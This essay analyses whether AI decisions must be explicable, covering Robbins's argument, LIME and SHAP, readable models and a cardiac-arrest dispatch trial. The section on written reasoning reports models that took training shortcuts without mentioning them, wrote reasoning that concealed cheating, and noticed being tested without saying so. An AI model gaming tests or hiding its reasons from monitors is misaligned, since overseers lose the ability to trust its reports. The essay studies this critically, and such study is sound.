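Robbins makes a concession about the second step, that the checker must *already* know which considerations are acceptable. He imagines a diagnostic model that counts a very specific eye colour as evidence of a disease. A doctor couldn't say whether this was a good reason, but researchers could test whether people with that eye colour have the disease more often. If they do, medicine gains a consideration no one had thought of. In his 2025 article, Robbins calls an explanation method used in this way a "hypothesis generator". He adds that the explanation doesn't have to match the model's workings perfectly, since a hint that holds up in testing is still valuable. Herzog likewise counts a longer-term gain in medical knowledge, as practice informs research, among the benefits of explicable AI.

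The concession does not change Robbins's conclusion. The explanation can't justify a diagnosis until researchers have tested the eye colour. Once they have, doctors or a rule-based program can use the eye colour themselves, so the learned model is a research tool and never needs to make the decision. He infers that the reason to make AI explicable is to gain knowledge, and that doing so is not a moral obligation.

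This works best if the research eventually ends. Banks get new kinds of customers and sell new products, and the economy changes, so a list of considerations that predicted repayment ten years ago may predict it poorly now. A bank that kept its rules up to date would have to return to the learned model repeatedly. Robbins could accept this, since the bank would use the model only for research, but the model would hardly be redundant.

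Testing can show that a consideration is relevant, but not that it is ethical to use. Suppose a bank's model finds that loan applicants who fill in the form in capital letters repay less often, and the pattern holds in later records. The bank still has to decide whether it is ethical to refuse people for this, since some may write in capitals because they had less schooling. A doctor seldom faces this problem, because a sign that reliably indicates a disease is usually a good enough reason to diagnose it.

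### Knowing a bad reason when one sees it

In his introduction, Robbins writes that requiring explicability "assumes that we have a list of considerations that are acceptable". But the loan officer in his example only needs to be able to judge a reason when she reads it, which people can often do without being able to produce such a list. Similarly, the judge in his courtroom example accepts the officer's report that the convict threatened further harm, though she could not have written down beforehand every fact an officer might report that would make someone high-risk.

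Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, objects to the third step. He calls the claim that anyone who can evaluate explanations could write the rule-based program "blatantly false". People can tell whether someone has correctly identified a cat, and on the right basis, but find it very hard to write rules that pick out all and only cats. They can tell whether a driver is good and makes decisions for appropriate reasons, but could not fully describe how they drive. He points out that engineers took up machine learning because of this difficulty.

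Driving is a better example than recognising a cat in a picture. Anyone can check for a cat by looking at the picture, so nobody needs the explanation. A driver's mistakes can kill, and an instructor who asks a pupil why she pulled out can judge her answer.

The third step also has an odd consequence when the decision-maker is a person. A bank manager can review her loan officers' reasons and overrule the bad ones. If being able to check their reasons were enough to write rules that replaced them, she could dismiss the officers and issue a manual. Some lending may be that simple, but being able to review a difficult case doesn't give her a rule for deciding it. Robbins can't easily reply that machines are different, because his first argument depends on treating people and machines alike.

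By 2025, Robbins accepted much of what Buijsman says. He writes that the whole point of machine learning is to reach classifications that people struggle to create themselves. His example is handwritten numbers, which a program learned to read in 1989. People write them in so many ways that nobody could state the rules. This is hard to reconcile with the third step, at least for images. His later argument relies instead on the claim that people can't check reasons they can't put into words.

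### A list of forbidden reasons

The loan officer could also catch the bad explanation just by checking it against a list of reasons that must never count, such as race, religion and height. Anti-discrimination law works roughly like this, since it bars lenders from refusing people on certain grounds and leaves most other grounds open. The bank would still need the model, because a list of forbidden reasons doesn't specify how to lend and no programmer could turn it into a lending program.

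Robbins answered in 2025 that a loan model probably would not have race as an input. It might learn to use stand-ins for race, such as an address, a name, or some combination of facts that nobody knows is connected with race. The bank could add the stand-ins it knows about to its list of forbidden reasons, but it uses a complex model to find patterns that people would miss. An officer checking explanations against that list would then approve ones that relied on stand-ins for race without noticing.

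He is right that the list catches only what its writers have thought of. But an auditor can also enforce it by comparing how often the model refuses people of different races, without knowing why it refuses them. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, reports that the philosopher Krishnan relies on such comparisons to argue that preventing discrimination doesn't require explainable models. If she is right, the forbidden list gives the bank a way to keep its learned model but weakens the case for requiring explanations of the model's decisions.

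The list also doesn't help with the eye colour, which is neither forbidden nor known to be a good reason. A doctor who rejected only forbidden reasons would have to accept it, while accepting only approved reasons would rule it out.

### Known factors and unknown weights

Someone who can list every acceptable consideration may still be unable to write the program. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) make this objection in a footnote to *Justifiability and AI*. They agree with much of Robbins's first argument, and say the catch would even support their own view that people need a justification of a decision more than an explanation of the model. But they think the catch is mistaken. A law school might agree that only college grades and LSAT (Law School Admission Test) scores should count in admissions, without knowing which combination of the two identifies the most talented students.

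Suppose applicant A has a grade average of 3.9 out of 4 and an LSAT score of 160, on a scale that runs from 120 to 180. Applicant B has a 3.4 and a 172. To combine the numbers, the school puts both on a scale from 0 to 1. A's grades become 3.9/4 = 0.975, and her test score becomes 40/60 = 0.667, because 160 is 40 points above the minimum. The school then gives grades a weight *w* and the test the remaining weight, 1 − *w*:

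score = *w* × grades + (1 − *w*) × test

| Applicant | Grades | Test | Score if grades count 0.8 and the test 0.2 | Score if grades count 0.4 and the test 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.975 | 0.667 | 0.913 | 0.790 |
| B | 0.850 | 0.867 | 0.853 | 0.860 |

The school prefers A with the first pair of weights and B with the second, though both choices rest on the same two acceptable considerations. A leads by 0.125 on grades and B by 0.2 on the test, so A ranks higher only if *w* is more than about 0.62. The school can't write its program without a value for *w*, and perhaps nobody on the admissions committee knows what it should be. The thresholds of 5,000 and 3,000 euros in Robbins's loan program raise the same problem, because a banker can know that income and debt matter without knowing where to set the thresholds.

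The school could learn *w* from its records of past students. It would choose a measure of how well they did, such as their first-year marks, and have a computer find the *w* that predicts this measure from their grades and test scores with the smallest average error. The result is a learned model, and the school needed it even though it knew all the acceptable considerations, so the fourth step doesn't follow.

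This objection proves less than it seems to, because the school's final model is one line of arithmetic. Anyone can read it, and the school could tell B exactly how it arrived at her score. Robbins, who criticises deep learning, could treat the weight as he treats the eye colour, as something to learn once and then write into an ordinary program. His 2025 article recommends avoiding "black-box models" where interpretability is required, and the school's formula would meet that requirement. The objection therefore shows that a decision which needs explaining may need a learned model, but it gives no reason to use an opaque one.

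It is hard for a model with only two factors to stay opaque. Even if the school trained a large neural network on grades and test scores, it could compute the network's output for every combination of the two and print the results as a chart on one page.

The example also shows why the model is hard to check. Suppose an admissions officer learns that the school chose B because the model gave grades a weight of 0.4 and the test 0.6. She would notice if the model had ignored grades, but she can't tell whether 0.4 is better than 0.5, because the school used a learned model precisely because nobody knew the right weights. She can approve the use of grades and test scores, but she has to trust the records and the method for the weights.

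She also has to trust the measure of success. The weights that best predict first-year marks might differ from those that best predict bar exam results, and the school has to choose between these measures before the computer can start. With jobs there may be no measure to choose, because hiring committees disagree about the weights themselves, such as how much a researcher's citations should count. A model trained on past hires would learn the weights earlier committees used, along with their prejudices. Robbins cites a case in which such software picked men for management positions because they were men.

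### Hundreds of factors, or none with a name

A bank may know 300 facts about each applicant. If its model is a weighted sum like the law school's, a reviewer could still read the 300 weights and remove any factor that looked improper, but would have little idea whether the right weight for the age of a savings account was 0.013 or 0.03. If the effect of one factor can depend on another, as when a high debt matters less for someone with a secure job, the reviewer would also have to consider 44,850 pairs of factors, as well as combinations of three or more. Robbins notes that the more data goes into a model, the harder its output is to explain, because changing the decision may require changing many inputs at once.

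Babic and colleagues prefer readable models for critical decisions where possible. But they say that such models are hard to build for data like images, text and health records, and that some complex models may have no equally good simple alternative. How often one exists is disputed. Where none exists, the objection about weights also becomes a reason to use an opaque model, because nobody could have written the weights by hand and no short formula captures them.

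People who know which considerations are acceptable can still apply that knowledge to an opaque model. The bank can choose which facts the model receives. Without an applicant's height, for example, the model can use height only through some stand-in. Engineers can also prevent it from ever treating a higher income as a reason to refuse. The bank would then have written part of the decision by hand and let the computer learn the rest, whereas the catch allows only a choice between written rules and machine learning. These limits also serve some of the purpose of an explanation. Combinations of facts remain a problem, because a first name, an address and a favourite shop may each look harmless but together come close to revealing someone's race, and an explanation that listed the three weightiest factors might still look respectable.

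With images, there may be no list of factors. A model that reads X-rays might rely on a texture in the pixels that no radiologist has a name for. Robbins similarly points out that a computer doesn't recognize a cat simply by looking for a tail and whiskers.

Highlighting part of an image can sometimes replace an explanation in words. Google's Lymph Node Assistant, a program that classifies lymph node tissue as cancerous or normal, can show how much each pixel of a slide affected its answer. A pathologist may recognise a type of cell in the highlighted area that often occurs in breast cancer, and can then judge whether the answer depended on a relevant part of the slide. But she can't be certain that the cell type affected the answer. Buijsman warns that when a shovel is highlighted in this way, people assume that the model detected a shovel, although it may have used the colour, the shape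 or some more complicated combination of features.

If the pathologist sees nothing she can name, her ability to recognise good reasons doesn't help, because she has never learned to judge textures. The catch is then irrelevant. The model isn't redundant, because nobody could have written rules to replace it. But if the diagnosis requires an explanation that a person can check, the first step alone rules the model out.

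### When the model finds and people judge

Chess commentators often use a program to see the best next move. Robbins writes that when it recommends something strange, they ask each other what the idea is. Once they see that the move prepares an attack on two pieces at once, they can judge that reason as well as any other, even though they would not have found the move themselves.

Medicine has similar cases. Suppose a model flags a chest scan that a radiologist had thought was normal. She looks again, finds a faint shadow, and diagnoses a tumour because of it. She already knew that such a shadow was a good reason for the diagnosis, so she meets the second step's condition. But she needed the model, because she had overlooked the shadow and couldn't have written rules for spotting it. The catch fails here because knowing which reasons are good is not the same as being able to find them in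 a particular case.

In his 2026 article, Buijsman builds a general proposal on this sort of arrangement. He argues that work should be designed so that the person who decides can explain the decision without referring to the opaque system that helped her. He would avoid uses in which the system does most of the deciding and people only check its outputs. Under this proposal, a hospital could use an opaque model even for high-risk decisions. Buijsman agrees with Robbins that the decision is what needs explaining, and he drops the requirement that the AI system itself be explicable.

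The proposal depends on the person's stated reasons being the ones that decided the case. A loan officer who was about to approve an application might see that the model recommends refusal, look through the file again, and find that the applicant changed jobs twice last year. The job changes may be relevant, but most files contain something similar, and she might have ignored them if the model had recommended approval. Her explanation would then hide the model's influence instead of replacing it. This is less of a problem for the radiologist, because a biopsy can show whether the shadow was a tumour, while no similar test can show whether a loan refusal was right.

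### The part nobody can check

A narrower version of the catch seems right. An explanation lets a person judge a model's reasons only as far as she can judge such reasons at all. A bank has cause to prefer an opaque model only if it does better than the rules and readable formulas people could use instead. If it does better because it uses good reasons that people had overlooked, a loan officer can learn those reasons from an explanation and judge them, so learned models aren't pointless wherever people need explanations. But if it does better because of weights, combinations or patterns that nobody can assess, the officer can't tell from even a complete and accurate explanation whether that part of the decision is sound. She would need evidence about results, which the bank lacks for the applicants it refused.

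Suppose the bank runs both the opaque model and the readable formula on every application. Where they agree, the bank could give the formula's reasons and would not need the opaque model for that applicant. Where the opaque model rejects someone the formula would have accepted, the officer should find out why. If the cause is a fact she recognises as a good reason, such as a second mortgage that the formula left out, she can refuse the loan and explain the refusal. But if 300 acceptable facts, weighted in a way nobody can evaluate, came out slightly against the applicant, she has an explanation and still can't tell whether the refusal is right.

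## Whether available explanations give a model's real reasons

The catch depends on the loan officer having a true account of what the bank's model did, but a bank with an opaque model would have to get its explanations from a post hoc method. Robbins names LIME and SHAP as the most popular. Both give each fact about an applicant a number meant to show how much it affected the output. Whether these numbers describe the model's real reasons depends on how the methods calculate them.

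### A straight line against a curve

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It works on any model, because the analyst only has to feed in cases and record the outputs. Babic and colleagues use the example of Steve, whom a bank's model has refused a loan. To explain the refusal, an analyst would proceed roughly like this:

1. Make many copies of Steve's application, each with small changes to his income, debts and other details.
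2. Run every copy through the opaque model and record its score.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like Steve's real application.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the facts, to the scores.
5. Report the weights in that sum as the explanation.

The simple model has to imitate the opaque one only for applicants very similar to Steve. Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant a risk score *y* = *x*², where *x* is the applicant's debt in tens of thousands of euros. For an applicant who owes 10,000 euros, *x* = 1. The scores at 0.9 and 1.1 are 0.81 and 1.21, so the score rises by 0.4 while *x* rises by 0.2, which gives a slope of 2. For an applicant who owes 30,000 euros, *x* = 3. The scores at 2.9 and 3.1 are 8.41 and 9.61, so the slope is 1.2/0.2 = 6. LIME therefore gives debt a weight of 2 in the first explanation and 6 in the second, even though the model applied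 the same rule to both applicants.

Babic and colleagues call the result a rationalisation of one person's decision, since the weights that fit Steve would not fit another applicant, just as a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere. In their view, such methods are supposed to give the actual reasons for the model's output, but at most they give reasons that might justify it.

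This seems a little harsh, because the slope of 6 is a fact about the model and correctly predicts what a small change in debt would do to the second applicant's score. The bank's mistake is using it to predict a larger change. Her score is 9 and has to fall by 5, so at 6 points per 10,000 euros she would need to pay off about 8,300 euros. She actually needs to pay off 10,000, because paying off 8,300 lowers *x* only to 2.17 and her score to 4.7, and the bank would refuse her again.

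### Sharing out the fare

SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, adapts a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1951 for dividing what a group earns or owes. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with two people who share a taxi for 20 dollars. Alice has a better rating with the taxi service than Bob. If she calls first, the ride costs 10 dollars and Bob adds another 10 when he joins. If Bob calls first, it costs 15 and Alice adds 5. Shapley's method averages what each person adds over the two possible orders:

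| Order | Alice adds | Bob adds |
|---|---|---|
| Alice calls first | 10 | 10 |
| Bob calls first | 5 | 15 |
| Average | 7.5 | 12.5 |

So Alice pays 7.50 and Bob pays 12.50, and each pays less than for a ride alone.

To explain a loan decision, SHAP treats the facts about the applicant as the passengers. The fare is the difference between her score and the score of some comparison case, such as an average applicant. The analyst starts from the comparison case, puts in the applicant's facts one at a time, and notes how much each one changes the score. With *n* facts there are *n*! possible orders, and the credit for a fact is its average effect over all of them:

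credit = (1/*n*!) × [sum over all orders of (score just after adding the fact − score just before)]

Ten facts can come in 3,628,800 orders, so in practice SHAP usually estimates the average.

Leaving an applicant's debts out of a loan application has a less clear meaning than Bob staying at home, because the model still needs some number for debt. For the woman who owes 30,000 euros, debt adds 9 points compared with owing nothing, but only 5 compared with owing 20,000. An explanation that gives either number without the comparison is incomplete.

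The credits can hide how facts work together, even though they always add up to the whole difference and so make the explanation look complete. Suppose another bank's model adds 6 points only when an applicant has both high debts and an insecure job. In either order, the first fact adds nothing and the second adds 6, so SHAP gives each 3. An applicant who reads these credits might expect a secure job to lower her score by 3 points, when it would lower it by 6.

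### Two methods and two main reasons

LIME and SHAP can also disagree about a single output. Suppose the woman who owes 30,000 euros changed jobs in the past year, and the first bank's model adds 7 points for that. Her score rises from 9 to 16. LIME gives debt a weight of 6 and the job change a weight of 7, so the job change looks more important. When SHAP compares her with somebody who has no debts and has not changed jobs, it assigns 9 points to debt and 7 to the job change, so debt looks more important.

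Neither result is wrong. LIME measures how quickly the score changes near this applicant, and SHAP measures how much each fact added to the score relative to the comparison. But a letter explaining "the main reason" for the refusal would give her job under one method and her debts under the other. An organisation that can choose the method can therefore choose which reason she receives.

A bank could deal with this kind of disagreement by stating which question its explanation answers, but instability is harder to address. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, cites Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola's 2018 finding that two almost identical cases with the same prediction can get dramatically different explanations. He thinks this is unavoidable when a simple model stands in for a complex one. Some of the variation may be real, since an irregular model can respond quite differently to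 two similar applicants. But LIME usually makes its altered copies at random, which adds more variation. An analyst can detect this added variation by running LIME twice on the same applicant. The bank's model hasn't changed between runs, so any difference comes from LIME.

Leonelli also objects that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. If an applicant shows that the weight on her debts is absurd, the bank can reply that the weight comes from LIME's linear approximation, not from the model used to refuse her application. She can still correct a wrong fact, such as the size of the debt, because that fact was an input to the model.

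### Grading a translation

These objections assume that people can compare an explanation with the model and find a mismatch. In his 2025 article, Robbins argues that nobody can do this. People use machine learning to find patterns they cannot put into words, so an explanation in words has to translate those patterns. Judging a translation requires knowing the original language, but nobody knows the language of these patterns, and anyone who did could translate it themselves. The explanation could therefore be a very poor translation without anyone being able to tell.

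Robbins gives the example of someone who knows no German. If he tells her that a German sentence means "have a nice day", she can't assess his translation. He also compares post hoc methods to an outside committee that guesses why a hiring committee chose a candidate. The outside committee sees the candidates' files and the result, but never speaks to the hiring committee.

However, a person who knows no German can test a translator. She can ask for the German for "please close the window", say it to a German speaker, and see whether the window closes. Engineers test explanations in a similar way. If SHAP attributes a refusal mostly to debt, they can lower the debt, rerun the model and see whether the score changes as expected. The outside committee could never do this, because engineers can rerun a model a thousand times with one fact changed each time, but no hiring committee will reconsider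 the same candidate that way.

A second test checks for omissions. The engineers keep the facts named in the explanation fixed and vary the others. If the score changes a lot, the explanation has left something out, perhaps a stand-in for race. The test is limited because engineers can't try every combination of 300 facts, and some combinations describe people who don't exist. A model's response to an applicant with a large salary and no job, for example, may reveal little about how it treats real applicants.

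Engineers can also change a model's internals instead of its inputs. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, altered the one internal feature they thought was causing a model's wrong answers, and its accuracy rose from 48.1% to 93%. Engineers can also try an explanation method on a model whose reasons they already know because they built it to use them. For example, they could hide Robbins's loan program and check whether LIME picks out income.

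The tests separate some good translations from bad ones, which Robbins argued nobody could do. His own article reports a concern that explanation methods perform much worse as models take in more parameters and data, which would be hard to establish if nobody could grade the methods. The tests can't show that an explanation captures everything in a model, and Robbins could rightly reply that a method that finds reasons people can state may still miss the ones they can't. His argument is stronger for the loan applicant, because she can't run the bank's model and has to rely on someone with access to test the explanation for her.

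### Reasoning in plain words

Large language models can write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, but the answer may depend on something the model never wrote down. The model generates this reasoning in the same way as any other text. A bank could ask a model to assess an application and read its steps, which seem to need no translation, without learning everything the assessment depended on.

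To measure how often this happens, researchers need independent evidence of what produced an answer. They sometimes have it when a model takes a shortcut in training. For instance, the model may make a program pass its tests without doing its job, and this can be visible in the program itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end.

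Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

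This run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so 36.4% is not an estimate of how often released models leave out their reasons. The run is more useful as a warning about training models to give acceptable explanations. If a lender penalised its model for mentioning postcodes, the model might still use them but leave them out of its reasoning. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

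It is hard to keep a model's written reasoning hidden from the system that scores the model in training. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error had exposed about 8% of a model's reasoning to that system. The error affected three of the company's models and went unnoticed for a long time. The disclosure gives people less reason to assume that these models hide nothing, though it doesn't show that they hide anything.

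Written reasoning can also be false, not just incomplete. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with open models that learned to cheat on their tasks. When training penalized the models for drifting too far from the original model, they still cheated, but their reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem, so someone who checked only the reasoning would have missed the cheating. Perhaps the penalty kept the reasoning close to what an honest attempt would look like.

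Newer models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's stated reasons can be useful even if the model made them up after acting. They trained three language models on everyday norms about fairness and cheating, or on inverted versions of those norms, and gave them 100 dilemmas. The stated reasons diverged systematically from the chosen actions. In dilemmas where the model is a personal assistant that discovers a secret its user is keeping from a partner, models trained on the inverted norms also defended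 keeping quiet with respectable phrases such as "setting boundaries". Nguyen and colleagues still defend the use of stated reasons, because people judge an actor by the account it offers rather than by processes nobody can observe, and because the wording helped the researchers trace behaviour back to the training data.

That is a good reason for developers to keep records of what their models write, but it doesn't help a loan officer who wants to know whether a postcode affected the score. People rely on officials' accounts without knowing what they were thinking, but officials, unlike language models, risk being found out and punished for giving false ones.

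### Reading the numbers inside

The alternative is to look inside the model. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn such a list into an English description, and a second copy to rebuild the list from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original.

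This is almost a direct answer to Robbins. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account of the method, acknowledges that nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what the numbers mean. The second copy allows an indirect check, much as someone who knows no German could check an English translation of a German sentence by having it translated back and comparing the two German versions.

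If a German sentence is translated into English and back, a good match with the original doesn't prove that the English is right. Two translators who both confuse north with south would return the German intact, even though the English was wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, so they checked their main findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt. The descriptions showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes registered that it was being tested without writing this in its output. They also helped researchers find the training data that had made an early version answer English questions in other languages. When AI agents investigated a model deliberately trained to misbehave, those with access to the descriptions did better than the baselines.

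Researchers can also compare such tools with each other. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) developed a new version of a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its work. In preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions did. Again, people seem able to judge which readout is better before they can read the model's representations directly.

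None of this fully explains why a model gave an answer. Lindsey writes that his team at Anthropic used to aim for a complete understanding of how neural networks work but now concentrates on research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while turning internal activity into text looks more feasible. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced a similar shift at Google DeepMind away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models.

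Partial tools suit developers looking for a particular problem, because a single confirmed finding is useful to them. A rejected applicant, however, needs assurance that nothing improper affected her score. A tool that finds no sign that the model used race can give her that assurance only if somebody has shown that it would have detected such use. The bank may not be able to use these tools if it rents the model from a company that does not share its internals.

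### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. In Leonelli's summary, Rudin argues that post hoc explanations are unstable, often unfaithful, and do not guarantee accountability. Robbins reaches the same practical conclusion in his 2025 article.

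This is attractive in the risk score example because the formula *y* = *x*² is short, exact and the same for everyone, while LIME needs a new, slightly wrong line for every applicant. A readable model can be accurate, as this formula is, although a single straight line for all applicants would also be readable and would give nearly all of them the wrong score. A readable model that matched an opaque one on every application would make the opaque one unnecessary, and one that didn't would misdescribe the opaque model for at least some applicants.

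Whether a bank would lose accuracy by switching to a readable model depends on its data. Babic and colleagues suggest asking whether a few underlying quantities capture most of the information in the records. They think this is often true, but that those quantities can be hard to find. So before concluding that readable models are less accurate, a lender would have to search seriously for a good one and compare it with the opaque model on borrowers whose records were not used to build either model. Trying one crude formula is not enough. Switching is more likely to reduce accuracy when the data are photographs or free text.

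Leonelli thinks language models have made Rudin's advice outdated in many fields, since "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". He proposes dividing the work between a language model and a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities. In his example, someone applies for a state benefit. The language model extracts facts such as income, employment and residency from the documents, and the network then works out whether the person is eligible. The claimant could challenge any variable or link in the network, because the network itself produced the result.

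The proposal is a design, and Leonelli describes the step of turning documents into variables as unsolved. If the language model misreads a letter and records that the claimant has a job, the network will reason correctly from a false premise, but she can see and correct the mistake.

Robbins's catch also applies to this design. Experts have to specify which variables count and how they affect eligibility, so they must already know most of what makes a decision acceptable. The language model only reads the letters, a task nobody could write rules for.

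## Whether tested accuracy makes explanation unnecessary

Explanations of opaque models can be wrong, and readable models can be less accurate. A hospital might therefore prefer to test an opaque model thoroughly and then use it without explanation. Several philosophers think this is acceptable even for high-risk decisions. In his 2026 article, Buijsman sets out their arguments and tries to answer them on their own terms.

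### Drugs, doses and track records

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that hospitals should judge AI by its results. Medicine often lacks a theory of why its treatments work. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. London therefore sees no reason to demand an explanation of how a diagnostic model works. If a hospital chose a less accurate model because it was easier to explain, some patients would go undiagnosed and others would have tests they didn't need.

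In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma based a similar argument on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that says a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't say how the process works. Most people trust their eyesight on these grounds. Durán and Jongsma say that a doctor can likewise be justified in trusting the chemotherapy dose a model recommends because the model is reliable.

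The most careful version of reliabilism requires more of a reliable model than a good test score. Engineers must have specified, coded and maintained the model properly, and its output must be a sensible indicator for the decision. Buijsman gives the example of a program that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well in a test and still fail the second condition, because experts don't think that facial structure indicates criminality. That condition is easy to apply to this program, since it receives only a face. It is much harder to apply to a bank's model with 300 inputs, because nobody can say whether the model relies on sensible indicators without knowing something about the grounds for its output. So this version of reliabilism may need some explanation.

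Krishnan (2020) similarly argues that people can find discrimination by comparing outcomes. She also suggests that when a doctor's judgement conflicts with the model's, it is enough for the doctor to know which facts the model took into account. For example, a doctor who knows that the model had no information about a patient's allergy can correct for that.

London's argument matters only where the opaque model is more accurate, and Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The comparison with drugs also implies that hospitals need trials of the models in use. A drug trial measures what happens to patients when doctors give them the drug, while a test on old records measures only how often the model is right, which is more like showing that a drug kills bacteria in a dish.

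### What accuracy means for a "good candidate"

A model has a track record only if people have repeatedly found out whether its outputs were correct. Biopsies can show whether a model classified a mole correctly, and in that case Robbins agrees with London, Durán and Jongsma. But no comparable test shows whether the label "good candidate" is correct. He adds that generated text isn't correct or incorrect as a whole either, although people can check its factual claims. A letter, for example, succeeds if it serves the writer's purpose.

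A company that advertises a hiring model as 85% accurate must therefore have replaced "good" with something it could check. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, did this openly in an experiment with recruiters. He needed right answers to score them against, so he built job applications from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematical skills, and he told the recruiters to select on mathematical ability alone. One of his models correctly judged whether applicants were above a threshold in mathematics about 85% of the time. Mathematical ability is a reasonable stand-in for suitability for a software engineering job, but a real employer would also want to know whether someone finishes projects or gets on with colleagues, which the 85% doesn't measure.

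Using a model can also change the results that people later judge it by. Suppose a company gives its most interesting projects to the new employees its model rated highest. Those employees will probably do better than the others, so the model will look accurate even if its ratings were arbitrary.

Krishnan's comparison of outcomes has a related problem. Suppose a bank refuses 30% of applicants from one group and 20% from another. The gap might come from prejudice in the training data or from a real difference in debts. To measure the model's mistakes in each group, the bank would have to know which refused applicants would have repaid, but it never lent to them. A hospital can compare missed cancers between groups because it eventually learns who had cancer.

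Reliabilism is therefore most convincing for diagnoses that a later test can confirm, and much less convincing for hiring and lending, which are among the decisions that first led people to demand explanations.

### Cardiac arrests in Copenhagen

In reply, Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter. High-risk systems usually advise a person who makes the final decision, so the outcome depends on what she does with the advice. She may reject correct advice (under-reliance) or accept wrong advice (over-reliance), so even a very accurate model may not lead to accurate decisions.

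Robbins uses the example of a program that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He thinks people should judge it "on its accuracy—not its reasons". He gave its accuracy as 93%, compared with 73% for human operators, and said it was about 30 seconds faster.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of such a system in Copenhagen. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, one program turned the call into text and a second predicted from the text whether someone was having a cardiac arrest. The system gave the dispatchers no explanations. Over 16 months, whenever the model's estimate passed a set threshold, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. After excluding false alarms, calls in which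 someone had already started resuscitation, and some other calls, Blomberg and colleagues were left with 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of these arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were no faster with the alert, taking about 1.7 minutes in both groups. The model detected more arrests than the dispatchers, and detected them earlier, but its alerts made no clear difference to what the dispatchers did.

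The results for all 169,049 calls that the model processed also show why "accuracy" is a poor measure here:

| | Cardiac arrests recognised | Other calls wrongly treated as cardiac arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers | 77.5% | 0.4% |
| Model | 85.0% | 2.6% |

Only 1,110 of the calls were about cardiac arrests. The model found about 940 of them and raised about 4,400 false alarms. Across all calls, the model was right about 97.3% of the time. The dispatchers were right about 99.5% of the time but missed more arrests. A program that never raised an alert would have been right 99.3% of the time. To judge the model, someone has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more arrest, because a test score can't determine that.

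The trial didn't test whether the lack of explanation led dispatchers to ignore the alerts. A simpler reason is that about four in five alerts were false, so dispatchers had good grounds to hesitate. Dispatchers also recognised nine in ten of these arrests without an alert, which left little room to improve. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. In hindsight, they think they should have trained the dispatchers more.

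Robbins also claimed that the program "cannot" cause harm, since at worst it fails to notice an arrest that the operator would have missed anyway, but this overlooks false alarms. If the dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. Another patient might then have waited longer. Operators might also come to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance and listen less carefully. The trial could not show whether this happened, because it compared only calls for which the model produced an alert.

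### Hotel reviews and job applications

As evidence of under-reliance, Buijsman cites an experiment by Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) cites an earlier finding that people alone get at most 62% of such reviews right, while a simple learned model gets about 87%. In Schemmer's experiment, each participant judged a review, saw the model's verdict, and could then change their answer. Each right answer earned 12 cents. For half of the participants, LIME also highlighted the words that had most influenced the model.

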